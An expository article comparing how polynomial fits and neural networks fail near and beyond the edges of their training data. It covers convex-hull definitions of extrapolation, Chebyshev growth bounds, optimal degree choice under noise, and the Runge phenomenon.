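# Extrapolation failure at the edges of a dataset: polynomial models and neural networks compared

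## What counts as the edge of a dataset

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers. For example, an ecologist might measure phosphorus (x) and algae (y) in a few hundred lakes, then fit a formula that estimates y for any x. The fitted formula is a regression model, and the pairs of measurements are its training data. A model can fit its training data closely and still be badly wrong elsewhere, and high-degree polynomials are notorious for this. Neural networks are now used for much of the same work, and whether they fail in the same way depends partly on what "elsewhere" means.

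Outputs rarely depend on the input alone. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that sensors give imperfect readings and people mislabel data. Statisticians therefore write y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the average output at input x and ε is noise, the variation that the input does not account for. A model should approximate f and ignore the noise.

The training range, or support, is the set of input values from which the training data came. With a single input it is an interval. Interpolation is prediction inside that range and extrapolation is prediction outside it. Mathematicians also say that a curve "interpolates the data" when it passes exactly through every data point, but this describes the fit, not where a new input lies. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, separates a strict version of the task, in which the curve must hit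 every point, from a flexible version, in which it may miss the points a little so that its shape can be simpler or smoother. The flexible version is usually better for noisy data.

### Polynomials and networks as weighted sums

A polynomial model of one input is a weighted sum of powers:

p(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c_d x^d

The highest power, d, is the degree. The functions in the sum, 1, x, x² and so on, are the model's basis. Legendre and Chebyshev polynomials are alternative bases that yield exactly the same set of curves. A least-squares fit uses the weights c₀ to c_d that minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − p(xᵢ))². Because the weights only multiply the basis functions, they can be found by solving a set of linear equations, even though the curve bends. These equations have a single solution as long as the data contain at least d + 1 different inputs.

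A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can pass through any n points with different inputs. In *Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets*, Cheng, Khomtchouk and colleagues (2018) call this an ephemeral "perfect fit" and note that many authors advise against going above degree 2 or 3, partly because of large fitted values at the edges of the data.

A neural network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum too:

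f(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + a_m σ(w_m x + b_m)

Each of the m terms is a hidden unit, which scales and shifts the input and then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation function. The most common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and rises linearly for positive z. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

Fitting a polynomial changes only the weights on fixed powers of x, whereas training a neural network also shifts and stretches its hidden units. The best fit can therefore no longer be found by solving linear equations. Instead, software starts from random constants and changes them in small steps that lower the squared error (gradient descent), and two runs may end in different curves. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has one or more hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of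 Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the whole function layer by layer, repeatedly multiplying by a matrix of weights, adding a vector of constants, and applying the activation function.

### Interior, edge strip and outside

Suppose the training inputs fill the interval from −1 to 1. Most of the interval is interior, where a new input has plenty of data on both sides. Near each endpoint is a strip that is still within the range, but where a new input has little data on one side. Outside the interval, all the data lie on one side of a new input and get farther away as it moves outward. The strip has no sharp inner limit because its width depends on the model and on the spacing of the points.

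People often fail to distinguish the strip just inside the edge of the data from the region outside it. When a plot shows a polynomial fitting badly "at the ends", readers have to look closely to see whether the problem starts before or after the last data point. Polynomials can fail in both places. In the strip, a high-degree polynomial forced through evenly spaced points can swing up and down between them, an effect known as the Runge phenomenon. Outside, the highest-power term dominates and the curve heads toward plus or minus infinity.

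The growth can occur without any wobble. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880, stays within 0.007 of the sine everywhere from −π to π, including the edge strip. At 2π, where the sine is zero, the polynomial is about 11.9. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the same contrast between periodic and polynomial explanations of the same window of data.

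Neural networks could share polynomials' oscillation, their growth, both or neither. Cheng and colleagues argue that networks are essentially polynomial regressions, which would suggest both. However, a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the outermost ones extend outward indefinitely, so the network follows a straight line as it leaves its data. Its predictions there can still be wrong. Valdenegro-Toro's opening example is a model trained on a sine between −π and π that cannot predict the curve correctly beyond those limits. A model can be wrong outside the range without its predictions growing rapidly, so the comparison with polynomials needs to distinguish the two.

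### Several inputs at once

The edge is harder to locate when there is more than one input. Comparing each input with its own range is too lenient a test. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, studied over 7,000 American lakes, using predictors such as maximum depth, road density and the share of farmland in the surrounding watershed. They warn that predictions may be unreliable for a new lake with a novel combination of values, even if each value is ordinary. For example, a dataset might include many very deep lakes and many heavily farmed watersheds, but no very deep lake in a heavily farmed watershed.

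If two inputs each range from 0 to 1 and nearly always take similar values, the data lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The corner (0, 1) is within both ranges, but it is about 0.71 from the nearest point on the diagonal, which is half the diagonal's length. A tutorial from SAS (2019), a maker of statistical software, shows a scatter plot of this kind, in which the lower left corner of the box bounding the data is empty.

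A stricter test uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For one input variable the hull is the interval between the smallest and largest value, for two it is the polygon a rubber band would form around the points, and for three it is a solid with flat faces. By this definition, a prediction for an input inside the hull is interpolation and one for an input outside it is extrapolation. To check a new input, a computer searches for weights that reproduce it. If none exist, the input is outside.

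Using the convex hull to define the edge of a dataset is an old idea in statistics. *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model* (Brooks, 1988) compares several common estimates of that domain with the hull and gives a simple procedure for classifying new inputs. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), Courrieu first applied the hull to feedforward networks in 1994.

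Ord distinguishes two ways a new point can fall outside data that all lie on a line or plane within a larger space. Extrapolation is prediction at a point on the same line or plane but beyond the data, while hyperpolation is prediction at a point off that line or plane. If every lake in the data had the same elevation, a prediction for a higher lake would be hyperpolation, because the data contain no variation in elevation.

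### Why almost every new point falls outside the hull

The proportions of the three zones change as the number of inputs grows. If the interior of a cube with sides of length 1 is everything at least 0.05 from every face, it makes up 90% of the range with one input and about 35% of the volume (0.9¹⁰) with ten. With a hundred inputs it makes up about 0.003%, and nearly all of the cube is edge strip.

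*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that when data have high intrinsic dimension, meaning they vary in many independent ways, generalising to new cases requires extrapolation even if those cases come from the same source as the training data. Points on a circle illustrate this, since none lies inside the convex hull of the others.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, quantify the effect, starting from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. For N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball, the theorem gives the probability that one more random point lies in their convex hull. As d grows, this probability goes to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and it roughly doubles with every two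 added dimensions.

Real data do not fill a ball. Photographs, for example, vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Balestriero and colleagues used simulated data to test whether this makes new points easier to enclose. Points confined to a flat four-dimensional slice were no harder to enclose when the space around the slice grew. Enclosing points along a single curve that bent through all the dimensions took exponentially more data as the number of dimensions grew, even though one number fixes each point's position on the curve. The amount of data needed depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

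They then tested images using ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 internal numbers. They used a copy already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. For the small photographs in CIFAR, it fell from 92% to 21% to zero. It fell most slowly for the handwritten digits in MNIST, from 95% to 52% to 14%.

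Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models in use are almost always extrapolating, in the sense of predicting outside the convex hull of their training data. They also conclude that this kind of extrapolation cannot be a sign of poor prediction, since many of these models predict very well. The geometric claim is hard to dispute. The claim about accuracy is inferred from the general success of such models, because the experiments count points inside and outside the hull but do not compare the errors made in each place. They end by calling for better geometric definitions.

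### Objections to the hull

According to Freeborn, the AI researcher François Chollet holds that the relevant kind of interpolation often takes place on the "latent manifold", the lower-dimensional and usually curved surface on which natural data are thought to lie. On a bent sheet of paper, a point halfway between two others along the sheet is off the straight line that joins them, so it can be outside the hull in three dimensions while still being between its neighbours on the paper. The simulated curve does not answer this objection, because Balestriero and colleagues measured the hull in the surrounding space.

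Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested whether test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images in a network's compressed hidden representation. The networks were trained to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and their last hidden layer had 128 units. An autoencoder compressed those 128 activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed them. Bonnasse-Gahot fed the reconstructed activations back into the original classifier and found that eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. In spaces that small, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

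Compression itself pushes points into the hull, which weakens the result. Balestriero and colleagues had shown this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but standard methods for plotting such data in two dimensions don't preserve this property. The accuracy check partly addresses this concern, since the compressed data kept the information the classifier needed. However, both image sets have only ten classes, and a task with richer outputs might need many more dimensions.

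Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor of whether the network classified a new image correctly, and that hull membership added nothing reliable. This finding matters more than the first for prediction near an edge. The two predictors could be compared directly because, with 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull. The network was likely to classify an image correctly if it was outside the hull but close to a training example, while an image inside the hull but far from any example was at risk of being misclassified. The two sides therefore agree that the hull is a weak guide to accuracy.

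A dataset's convex hull can enclose empty space, like the middle of a ring of data. *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of environmental exposures, cautions that regions inside the hull may contain few or no observations. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) does not treat every point outside the hull as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. When there are more input variables than observations, the hull is flat and new points almost never fall on it, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing it useless in that case.

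There are several other ways to define the edge of a dataset. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes interpolation as prediction where the training data are dense enough. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the data's centre relative to their spread in each direction. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a new sample at the same Euclidean distance from a loose cluster and a tight one. The sample's Mahalanobis distance from the tight cluster is more than three times its Mahalanobis distance from the loose one.

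For linear regression, Bartley and colleagues describe a rule from the statistician R. Dennis Cook based on leverage, the variance of a least-squares prediction divided by the noise variance. If X is the table of training inputs, the leverage at a new input x₀ is x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀, and the prediction counts as extrapolation when this exceeds the largest leverage among the training points. With a constant term in the model and n data points, leverage equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so the two measures rank points identically. The boundary is an ellipsoid that contains the convex hull of the training points and some empty space outside it.

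With a single input, most of this disagreement disappears. The hull is the interval from the smallest input to the largest, and beyond its ends the distance to the nearest data point equals the distance past the edge. The disagreement returns only when the data have a gap. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, a prediction at 2 is interpolation by the hull definition, yet it is one unit from the nearest data point.

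## How fast a polynomial grows beyond its data

A polynomial's highest-power term dominates far from the data because doubling x multiplies that term by 2^d, where d is the degree, and every other term by less. At degree 10, each doubling then multiplies the output by roughly 1,000. The two ends of the curve go in the same direction if the degree is even and in opposite directions if it is odd.

Just past the edge, however, the highest power is a poor guide. Consider the polynomial

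512x¹⁰ − 1280x⁸ + 1120x⁶ − 400x⁴ + 50x² − 1

which stays between −1 and 1 for every x from −1 to 1. At x = 1.1 its first term is about 1,330, but the whole polynomial is only about 42, because the other terms cancel most of the first. At x = 10 the first term and the whole differ by less than 3%.

### The Chebyshev growth law

Suppose again that the training range runs from −1 to 1. Any other interval can be rescaled to this one by subtracting its midpoint and dividing by half its width. If the phosphorus readings in the lake example ran from 10 to 110, a new lake at 115 would sit at x = 1.1, past the edge by 5% of the range's width.

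The polynomial above is the tenth Chebyshev polynomial, T₁₀. According to Sachdeva and Vishnoi (2013), in *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms*, Pafnuty Chebyshev started this area of mathematics while trying to improve a linkage in James Watt's steam engine. The family begins with T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x, and each later member follows from the previous two: T_n = 2x·T_{n−1} − T_{n−2}. Inside the range, T_n(cos θ) = cos(nθ), so T_n never leaves the band from −1 to 1. It touches the top and bottom of the band alternately, at the n + 1 inputs x = cos(jπ/n) for j = 0, 1, …, n. For x above 1,

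T_n(x) = cosh(n arccosh x) = ½(x + √(x² − 1))ⁿ + ½(x − √(x² − 1))ⁿ

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, (e^u + e^(−u))/2, and arccosh is its inverse. The second part is soon negligible, so T_n(x) is roughly half of (x + √(x² − 1))ⁿ. At a fixed outside point the growth is therefore exponential in the degree. Each extra degree multiplies the value by about 1.56 at x = 1.1 and by about 2.62 at x = 1.5.

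No polynomial of the same degree that stays between −1 and 1 inside the range is larger in absolute value than T_n at any point outside it. Sachdeva and Vishnoi prove this by contradiction. Suppose such a polynomial p were larger than T_n in absolute value at an outside point y. Multiplying p by a constant smaller than 1 in absolute value then gives a polynomial q that equals T_n at y and stays strictly between −1 and 1 inside the range. T_n swings from one limit to the other n times inside the range, so the two curves cross on every swing. The difference T_n − q therefore has n zeros inside the range and one more at y. A polynomial of degree at most n has at most n zeros unless it is zero everywhere, and T_n − q is not, so p cannot exist.

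The proof uses the size of p only at the n + 1 points where T_n equals −1 or 1. *Sketching and Streaming Entropy via Approximation Theory* (2008) states the bound for polynomials that are required to stay between −1 and 1 only at those points. For degree 10 there are 11 such points, and they are closest together near the ends of the interval, with the three rightmost at about 0.81, 0.95 and 1.

The table gives T_n(x), the largest value a polynomial of degree n can reach at x if it stays between −1 and 1 inside the range.

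| Degree | x = 1.01 | x = 1.1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.42 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 4.65 | 61.5 | 362 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 42 | 7,560 | 262,000 |
| 20 | 8.47 | 3,560 | 114 million | 137 billion |

Low-degree polynomials grow fairly slowly beyond their data. Among polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1], a quadratic can reach only 1.42 at x = 1.1, while a polynomial of degree 20 can reach more than 3,000. High-degree polynomials can also start growing steeply closer to the edge. A theorem of A. A. Markov limits the slope of such a polynomial inside the interval to n², where n is its degree, and the Chebyshev polynomial T_n reaches that slope at the edge. T_n doubles within about 0.87/n² of the edge, which is 0.009 for degree 10 and 0.002 for degree 20.

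The error of a fitted polynomial can grow this fast too. Suppose the true function f and the fitted polynomial p are both polynomials of degree at most n, and p is within ε of f everywhere inside the range. Then p − f is a polynomial that stays between −ε and ε inside the range, so its absolute value outside is at most ε·|T_n(x)|. The error reaches this limit if p = f + ε·T_n. With ε = 0.01, the two curves would look like a single line when plotted inside the range, but at degree 10 they could be 0.42 apart at x = 1.1 and 76 apart at x = 1.5. At degree 20 they could be 36 apart at x = 1.1.

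A typical error is a weighted sum of the Chebyshev polynomials T₀ through T_n, and its weight on T_n may be small. A small weight delays the growth but does not change its eventual rate.

The guarantee also requires a limit on the degree. Adding T₃₃(x)/T₃₃(1.1) to any curve changes it by less than one millionth inside the range and by exactly 1 at x = 1.1. Higher degrees can make the change inside the range as small as one likes. *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) proves a general version of this for analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. Exact values on an interval determine such a function everywhere it extends, but values with any error, however small, put no limit on it at any point outside the interval unless one assumes something more.

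### Choosing a degree when the true function is not a polynomial

Few real relationships are polynomials of known degree. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, worked out how far a polynomial fit can extrapolate when the true function f is smooth but need not be a polynomial. Their data are N + 1 equally spaced readings of f between −1 and 1, each with an error of up to ε. They assume that f is analytic and measure its smoothness by its behaviour at complex inputs, numbers of the form x + iy with i² = −1.

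The function f(x) = 1/(1 + x²) shows why complex inputs matter. On the real line it is a smooth hump, but it is infinite at x = i and x = −i, where 1 + x² is zero. These two points limit how well a polynomial can follow the hump, even though they lie off the real line.

Demanet and Townsend measure the distance to such trouble spots with the Bernstein ellipse, an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1. Its parameter ρ is the sum of its two half-axes, which are (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 along the real line and (ρ − 1/ρ)/2 across it. As ρ approaches 1, the ellipse flattens onto the interval [−1, 1]. A function's ρ is that of the largest ellipse inside which the function stays analytic and below some bound Q, so a larger ρ means a smoother function.

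For 1/(1 + x²), the ellipse can widen until it touches i. Its shorter half-axis is then 1, which gives ρ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and its tip on the real line is at x = √2, or about 1.41. (Strictly, f has no finite bound on that ellipse, so the theorem applies to every slightly smaller one. The figures below use ρ = 1 + √2 and Q = 1.)

The extrapolation error then follows in a few steps. Write f as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a₀T₀ + a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + …. The weights shrink at least as fast as ρ^(−k): the k-th is at most 2Qρ^(−k). Outside the range, T_k grows no faster than (x + √(x² − 1))^k, so the k-th term is at most 2Q·r^k, where

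r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ

When x is inside the ellipse, r is below 1 and the terms still shrink. A polynomial of degree M omits the terms after the M-th, which causes an error of about Q·r^(M+1)/(1 − r). This error falls as the degree rises. Measurement errors also change the fitted coefficients by roughly ε, and the growth of the Chebyshev polynomials amplifies this change to about ε(x + √(x² − 1))^M, which rises with the degree.

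The table compares the two parts for 1/(1 + x²) at x = 1.2, with readings accurate to one millionth. It leaves out constant and slowly changing factors.

| Degree M | Missing terms | Magnified noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.0004 | 128 |

The two parts are equal when ρ^M = Q/ε, so the best degree is about

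M* = log(Q/ε)/log ρ

rounded down. Here M* is 15. The outside point x has dropped out of the formula, so one degree is nearly best at every point between the edge of the data and the tip of the ellipse. Noisier data call for a lower degree, and smoother functions do too, since a few terms already capture them.

The fit also needs enough readings to support its degree. Demanet and Townsend require the degree M to be at most ½√N, where N is the number of readings. Near the edge, a polynomial of degree M can turn within a distance of about 1/M², and equally spaced readings must be at least that close together to determine it. Degree 15 therefore requires about 900 readings. They report that M up to 2√N behaves much the same in practice, which would reduce the number needed to about 60. When there are too few readings to support M*, they set M to ½√N, and the error then depends on the number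 of readings and hardly at all on the noise. With 101 readings, the condition allows only degree 5, and the missing terms amount to about 0.27 at x = 1.2 even with perfect readings.

With enough readings and degree M*, the error at x is at most

Q/(1 − r) · (ε/Q)^α, where α(x) = −log r/log ρ

times a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. The exponent α is 1 at the edge of the data, where the error is proportional to the noise, and falls to 0 at the tip of the ellipse, where shrinking the noise no longer helps. For 1/(1 + x²) and noise of one millionth, ε^α is about 0.001 at x = 1.1, where α is 0.50. At x = 1.2, α is 0.29 and the figure is about 0.017. The true value there is 0.41, so the prediction is still useful, though the factor 1/(1 − r) adds a further multiple of about 4. At x = 1.3 the figure is 0.14, more than a third of the true value.

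Trefethen describes the exponent α in terms of digits. If the data determine a function to d digits inside their range, they determine it to α·d digits outside. Six accurate digits inside the range become fewer than two at x = 1.2, and each extra digit at that point requires more than three extra digits in the data.

He also gives an example from Chebfun, software that represents functions by polynomials accurate to about 16 digits. For log(1 + x²), which is also singular at i and −i, Chebfun uses a polynomial of degree 38, and the formula for M* gives about 40. At the complex input i/2, well away from the interval, the polynomial still agrees with the true value to about eight digits.

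Extrapolation at the optimal degree can be useful even with ordinary measurements. If readings of 1/(1 + x²) are accurate only to 0.01, the best degree is 5, and about 110 readings satisfy the condition on N. Ignoring constant factors, the error is then about 0.05 at x = 1.05, where the true value is 0.48, and about 0.1 at x = 1.1. A fit of degree 20 to the same data could magnify the noise to about 70 at x = 1.1. This calculation supports the old advice against high degrees, although a very smooth function or very precise data can justify a degree well above 2 or 3.

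### No other method does better on the same assumptions

Demanet and Townsend then prove that no other method can extrapolate meaningfully more accurately than a polynomial from the same readings. They construct a function g by summing only the high-order terms of a Chebyshev series, ρ^(−n)T_n(x) for n from about M* upward, and scaling the sum by (ρ − 1)/ρ. Inside the range, every T_n is at most 1 in size and the weights shrink geometrically, so g never exceeds ε. Outside, each T_n grows at its usual rate, and g rises to at least a constant times ε^α/(1 − r), the same rate as the error of the polynomial fit.

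Suppose every reading is zero. The true function could be zero everywhere, or it could be g, with errors in the readings that cancel it at the data points. A method has the same data in both cases and must give the same answer, so in one of them it is wrong by at least half of g(x). This is true of any method, including splines, rational functions (one polynomial divided by another) and neural networks.

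With the data above, accuracy falls from six digits to fewer than two at x = 1.2 because of the noise and the weakness of the smoothness assumption, rather than the use of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 15 gets close to the best possible result. The avoidable error comes from using too high a degree. At degree 30, the magnified noise is 128.

Beyond the tip of the ellipse, more of the error comes from using polynomials. No method has a guarantee there, because a function that satisfies all the assumptions could become infinite just past the tip. But polynomials have enormous errors there, even with perfect data. *Fast and stable approximation of analytic functions from equispaced samples* (2021) shows that a good polynomial approximation need not exceed a fixed size inside the ellipse, and that beyond it the limit on its size grows exponentially with the degree. For 1/(1 + x²), the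 Chebyshev series cut off at degree 20 matches the function to within seven billionths inside the range and to about 0.0015 at x = 1.2. At x = 2, it gives about 3,000 when the true value is 0.2, so predicting zero would be far more accurate.

Demanet and Townsend's experiment shows the boundary without added noise. They fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 40 to 1/(1 + x²) and recorded the errors at points from x = 1 to x = 1.5. Below √2, the error shrank geometrically as the degree rose, as their theorem predicts. When they repeated the test with 1/(1 + 2x²), a narrower hump that becomes infinite at complex points closer to the real line, the boundary moved in to about 1.22.

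The lower bound applies only when nothing is known about f except its smoothness. If f is known from theory to have the form 1/(a + bx²), two constants are enough to describe it. A fit within one millionth of the truth inside the range then predicts the value at x = 10 to within one ten-millionth. Trefethen makes a similar point about functions that are analytic except at isolated singularities. He calls rational functions, which can have such singularities themselves, the crucial tool for continuing a function past the region where series of polynomials converge.

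Accuracy falls just as quickly under the weaker assumption that the function is analytic and bounded. Trefethen considers such a function on a long strip of half-width 1 in the complex plane, with its values known only at one end. At a distance of 2π along the strip, the number of correct digits has shrunk by a factor of about 15,000, so three correct digits there would require 45,000 at the start.

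### What random noise changes

The analysis so far assumes that each reading could be wrong by up to ε in the most damaging direction. With such noise, extra readings stop helping once N is large enough for degree M*. Real measurement errors are often closer to random and independent, and a least-squares fit then averages them out. Demanet and Townsend find that when the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the noise part of the error shrinks by a further factor of √N.

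More data can bring the extrapolation error as close to zero as desired, but slowly. The degree has to rise so that fewer terms are missing, and each extra degree magnifies the noise again. At x = 1.2, each degree multiplies the noise by 1.86, so the number of readings has to grow about 3.5-fold for every degree added. If s/√N replaces ε in the earlier formula, where s is the standard deviation of the noise, a hundred times as many readings would only halve the error at x = 1.2. Demanet and Townsend describe the amount of data required as "quite prohibitive".

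Averaging works much better inside the range. In *Polynomial Approximation of Noisy Functions*, Matsuda and Nakatsukasa (2024) took more than four million noisy readings of 1/(1 + 25x²), with noise of standard deviation 0.0001, at inputs clustered toward the ends of the range. They chose the degree with Mallows' C_p, a statistical criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of weights and does not require the noise level in advance. This gave a polynomial of degree 76 that was accurate to about one millionth, a hundred times better than a single reading. The formula for M* with s/√N in place of ε gives about 85, so a criterion that uses only data inside the range gives nearly the degree that extrapolation requires. The function's smoothness still limits extrapolation, though. This function becomes infinite at i/5, which puts the tip of its ellipse at x = 1.02, and even millions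 of readings guarantee nothing past that point.

If the true function is a polynomial of degree at most n, and the analyst knows n, there is no such boundary. The least-squares prediction is then right on average at any distance, and only its random error grows. Broniatowski and Celant (2014), in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs*, explain which inputs to measure to minimize this error at one chosen point outside the range. Paul Hoel and Arnold Levine's solution puts all the measurements at the n + 1 inputs in the range where T_n equals 1 or −1. For a straight line, these are the two ends of the range. To predict at x = 1.5, five-sixths of the measurements go to x = 1 and one-sixth to x = −1. The standard error is then 1.5σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m the number of measurements, compared with 1.8σ/√m for an even split.

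For degree n, the smallest possible standard error at x is σ·T_n(x)/√m, so the Chebyshev growth law applies to random errors as well as worst-case errors. In *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019) prove that the two are linked because finding the placement of measurements that minimizes variance at a point outside the data is equivalent to finding the bounded polynomial that grows most there. The equivalence also holds with several inputs.

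Even with the best placement, the number of measurements needed rises steeply with the degree. Predicting at x = 1.1 with a standard error no larger than the noise in a single reading takes four measurements for a quadratic, about 1,800 at degree 10, and almost 13 million at degree 20. Broniatowski and Celant call knowledge of the degree "an important and strong assumption". If the true function has a small additional term of higher degree, extra measurements at the same n + 1 points will reduce the random error but not the error from omitting that term.

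## Why polynomial fits go wrong just inside the edge

The growth law applies to polynomials that stay small throughout the training range. A high-degree fit may not stay small there, because it can swing widely in the edge strip.

### The Runge phenomenon

In 1901 the German mathematician Carl Runge showed that polynomial fits can go wrong just inside the edge even with perfectly accurate readings of a very smooth function. The standard example is f(x) = 1/(1 + 25x²) on the range from −1 to 1, a hump that is 1 at the centre and about 0.04 at each end. As n increases, the polynomial of degree n through n + 1 evenly spaced readings of f approaches f only in the middle of the range.

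The table gives the largest distance between f and the fitted polynomial. The last column is for a different set of inputs, the Chebyshev points, explained below.

| Degree | Even spacing, gap nearest x = 0 | Even spacing, outermost gaps | Chebyshev points, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.92 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.0015 | 60 | 0.018 |

At degree 5 the main problem is that the curve misses the peak, because six points are too few to capture the hump. At degree 20 the curve follows the peak almost perfectly but is wrong by about 60 near x = 0.975, where the true value is 0.04. Beyond degree 20, every two additional degrees roughly double the error near the ends. For this function, the error shrinks as the degree rises only where x is between about −0.73 and 0.73.

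A standard formula for the error shows why the ends suffer. If x₀ to x_n are the data points, then

f(x) − p(x) = f⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(ξ)/(n + 1)! · (x − x₀)(x − x₁)…(x − x_n)

where f⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is the (n + 1)-th derivative of f and ξ is some point in the range. The product multiplies the distances from x to all the data points. In the middle of the range, no data point is more than about 1 away. Near an end, the distances run up to 2, and many more of them are large. With 21 evenly spaced points the product is about 0.000000004 at x = 0.05 and about 0.0002 at x = 0.975, more than 50,000 times as large.

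Whether this matters depends on the other factor, which measures how sharply f can bend. The previous section's hump, 1/(1 + x²), is gentler, and a polynomial through 21 evenly spaced readings of it is wrong by only about six millionths near the ends. The difference again comes from complex inputs. The trouble spots of 1/(1 + 25x²), at ±i/5, are much closer to the range than those of 1/(1 + x²), at ±i. Trefethen and Weideman (1991), in *Two Results on Polynomial Interpolation in Equally Spaced Points*, explain that for even spacing to work in general, f must be analytic throughout a lens-shaped region around the range. This region reaches to about ±0.53i on the imaginary axis, so it contains the trouble spots of the narrow hump but not those of the wide one.

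### Lebesgue constants

Even when the function is gentle enough, evenly spaced points magnify any error in the readings. The fitted polynomial is a weighted sum of the readings,

p(x) = y₀ℓ₀(x) + y₁ℓ₁(x) + … + y_nℓ_n(x)

where ℓ_j is the polynomial of degree n that equals 1 at x_j and 0 at all the other data points. If every reading is off by at most ε, the curve at x is off by at most ε times |ℓ₀(x)| + … + |ℓ_n(x)|. The largest value of this sum inside the range is the Lebesgue constant, Λ_n. It depends only on where the points are and has nothing to do with f.

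The Lebesgue constant Λ_n also limits the largest error of the polynomial through the data, which is at most (1 + Λ_n) times the largest error of the best polynomial of the same degree.

The Lebesgue constant Λ_n, the largest factor by which interpolation can amplify errors in the data, grows like 2ⁿ⁺¹/(e·n·log n) for evenly spaced points and like (2/π) log n for Chebyshev points, where log is the natural logarithm. At degree 20, it is about 11,000 for even spacing and about 3 for Chebyshev points. If readings of 1/(1 + x²) are accurate to 0.01, a degree-20 polynomial through evenly spaced readings could therefore be wrong by more than 100.

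Trefethen and Weideman call the history of the formula for evenly spaced points "an unfortunate tale of duplicated efforts". A. H. Turetskii published it in 1940 and Arnold Schönhage derived it again in 1961, but few people noticed either paper, and later authors kept proving weaker versions.

Their proof uses Isaac Newton's formula for the polynomial through evenly spaced points, which shows where the powers of 2 come from. The formula starts with the leftmost reading and adds a multiple of the first difference (the second reading minus the first), then a multiple of the second difference (the change in the first difference), and so on up to the n-th. Suppose the errors in the readings alternate between +ε and −ε. Their first differences are then ±2ε, their second differences are ±4ε, and their n-th difference is ±2ⁿε, which is about a million times ε in size at degree 20.

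Newton's formula multiplies the n-th difference by a number that depends on x. At degree 20, this number is about 0.003 halfway between the first two points, so the last term alone shifts the curve by about 3,400ε. In the middle of the range it is about 0.0000002, and the term shifts the curve by only 0.2ε. By symmetry, the effect is as large near the right end as near the left.

The same argument shows how quickly a function can vary before evenly spaced points fail. Taking differences of a wave multiplies its height by a fixed factor, which is 1 when there are six data points per wavelength. With fewer points the factor exceeds 1, and repeated differences grow. Trefethen and Weideman prove that polynomials through evenly spaced points converge to a wave across the whole range only if there are at least six points per wavelength. Fewer are enough if only the middle matters. Chebyshev points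 need an average of only π per wavelength.

Computers cannot avoid the problem, because they store most numbers with a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶. At degree 50, the Lebesgue constant for evenly spaced points is several trillion, so rounding alone can cause errors of about a thousandth near the ends. At degree 100, rounding can ruin the curve.

### Crowding the points toward the ends

The Chebyshev points are the n + 1 inputs, cos(jπ/n) for j = 0 to n, at which T_n equals 1 or −1. Spacing n + 1 points evenly from end to end of a semicircle whose diameter is the range, then dropping each one straight down onto the diameter, gives the same points. For n = 20, the outermost gap is about 0.012 and the central gap is about 0.156, whereas even spacing makes every gap 0.1.

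Crowding the points toward the edges shortens the distances in the error formula's product where they were too long. With 21 Chebyshev points, the product stays below about 0.000002 across the range. That is about a hundred times smaller than the largest value for even spacing, though several hundred times larger than the value for even spacing at the centre. Chebyshev points are therefore less accurate in the middle, where even spacing had accuracy to spare. This is also why they do worse than even spacing on the narrow hump at degree 5, where the largest error is still at the peak.

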